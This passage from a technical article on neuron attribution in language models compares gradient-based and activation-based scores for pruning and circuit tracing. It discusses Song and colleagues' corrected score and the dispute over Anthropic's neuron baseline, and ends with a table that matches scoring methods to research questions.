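Song and colleagues attribute the errors in gradient times activation to this dependence of later layers on earlier ones. Recomputing the scores after switching off neurons in each layer would take many more passes. They instead add an estimate of the error to every score:

corrected score_i = g_i x_i + ½ |x_i| √(Σ g_k²)

Here x_i is the neuron's activation, g_i is its gradient, and the sum covers all neurons in the layer. The derived upper bound on the error is |x_i| √(Σ g_k²), and the lower bound is zero. In Phi-2, the measured errors averaged a little under half of the upper bound, which is why the formula has a factor of ½.

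The derivation relies on a lemma that gradient-times-activation scores have the same total in every layer. The lemma doesn't hold for ordinary gradients across a normalisation step, where the scores before the step can sum to zero. The bound therefore isn't guaranteed for real transformers, and support for the correction comes from the experiments.

The formula also makes the corrected score similar to activation magnitude. Suppose the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer all have gradients of about the same size, g. The square root is then about 120g, so the added term is about 60 times as large as the original score. Ranking by the corrected score would be almost the same as ranking by |x_i|. Only neurons with gradients tens of times larger than usual would move far in the ranking.

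Yet the corrected score reached 24.48 on Llama-3-8B, against 13.58 for activation magnitude. A few neurons with extreme gradients might account for the difference. Counting the units that both rankings keep would help test this.

The activation baseline may also be weaker than it should be. When Song and colleagues removed only the weakest 20% of MLP neurons from Phi-2, the BLEU score fell from 33.9 to 24.3. In the 23-model study by inneratom-ai, removing more than 60% of the neurons from dense Gemma 3 models raised the loss by only 2.9%. Generating a whole answer is a harder test than predicting one token because errors can accumulate, but the difference between these results is large enough to justify checking the baseline before relying on the size of the improvement.

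Song and colleagues report that they can switch off 60% of Llama-3-8B with a loss of less than 5%. The BLEU score falls from 26.52 to 21.66, a loss of 4.86 points, or 18% of the original score. Computing the corrected neuron score requires a forward and a backward pass through the full model, which takes more computation than generating the token normally, so for practical use they propose training a small network to predict which neurons to keep.

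### The dispute over Anthropic's neuron baseline

The choice between gradients and activations also affects a disagreement about whether researchers need learned features. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic compared transcoder features with ordinary neurons. They set every neuron with an activation below a threshold to zero and built their graphs of the model's computation from the remaining neurons. Across a range of thresholds, transcoders did substantially better on the paper's measures of interpretability and of how well the units reproduced the model.

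Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues could have made a simpler comparison by replacing the transcoder features with all the neurons and using their gradient-based tracing method to determine which ones mattered. Instead, the method traced connections only between neurons that passed the activation threshold, which excluded weakly active neurons even if they had a large influence on the answer. If the threshold applied to signed activations, as the description implies, it would also have excluded neurons with strongly negative activations.

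Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, so for the graph comparisons they set the threshold where neurons were about as interpretable as the features in their smallest transcoders. This is a reasonable way to compare explanations made of equally interpretable parts, but it doesn't show how well neurons can account for a prediction when we select them by their influence on it.

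Other evidence supports the objection. Ameisen and colleagues themselves found that a feature's influence in their graphs predicted the effect of ablating it significantly better than its activation did. Shilov and colleagues' comparison, in which activation scores had low coverage, supports it for neurons. Arora and colleagues found small, faithful neuron circuits when they selected neurons by gradients. Their groups for the Dallas question matched the categories that Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model.

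Still, nobody seems to have run the missing comparison with Anthropic's models and measures. Arora and colleagues used different models and measured faithfulness on narrow tasks, while Ameisen and colleagues also measured how short and complete their graphs were on varied text. The 2025 result is weak evidence against neurons in general, but the later results don't prove that neurons would match transcoders on every measure. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their method could use neurons and still give useful insights.

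### Choosing a score

The best score depends on the question, and each one needs a test that matches it.

| Question | Score to start with | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What kinds of text is this unit active on? | Activation, compared with the unit's usual range | Predict its activation on new text |
| Which units would change the output if we adjusted them slightly? | Raw gradient, corrected for each unit's scale | Make small changes to the activations |
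| Which units would change this prediction if we set them to zero? | Gradient times activation | Zero ablation, singly and in groups |
| Which units make the model respond differently to two matched prompts? | Gradient times the difference in activation, or RelP | Counterfactual ablation |
| Which units support an answer together, even if each has a substitute? | Conductance, or integrated gradients over a whole layer | Ablate different subsets of the group |
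| Which small set of units is enough for a task? | RelP, or a ranking learned with Matryoshka attribution | Faithfulness and completeness on new prompts |
| Which neurons can we skip to save computation? | Activation magnitude, with the corrected score as an alternative | Quality of generated text |
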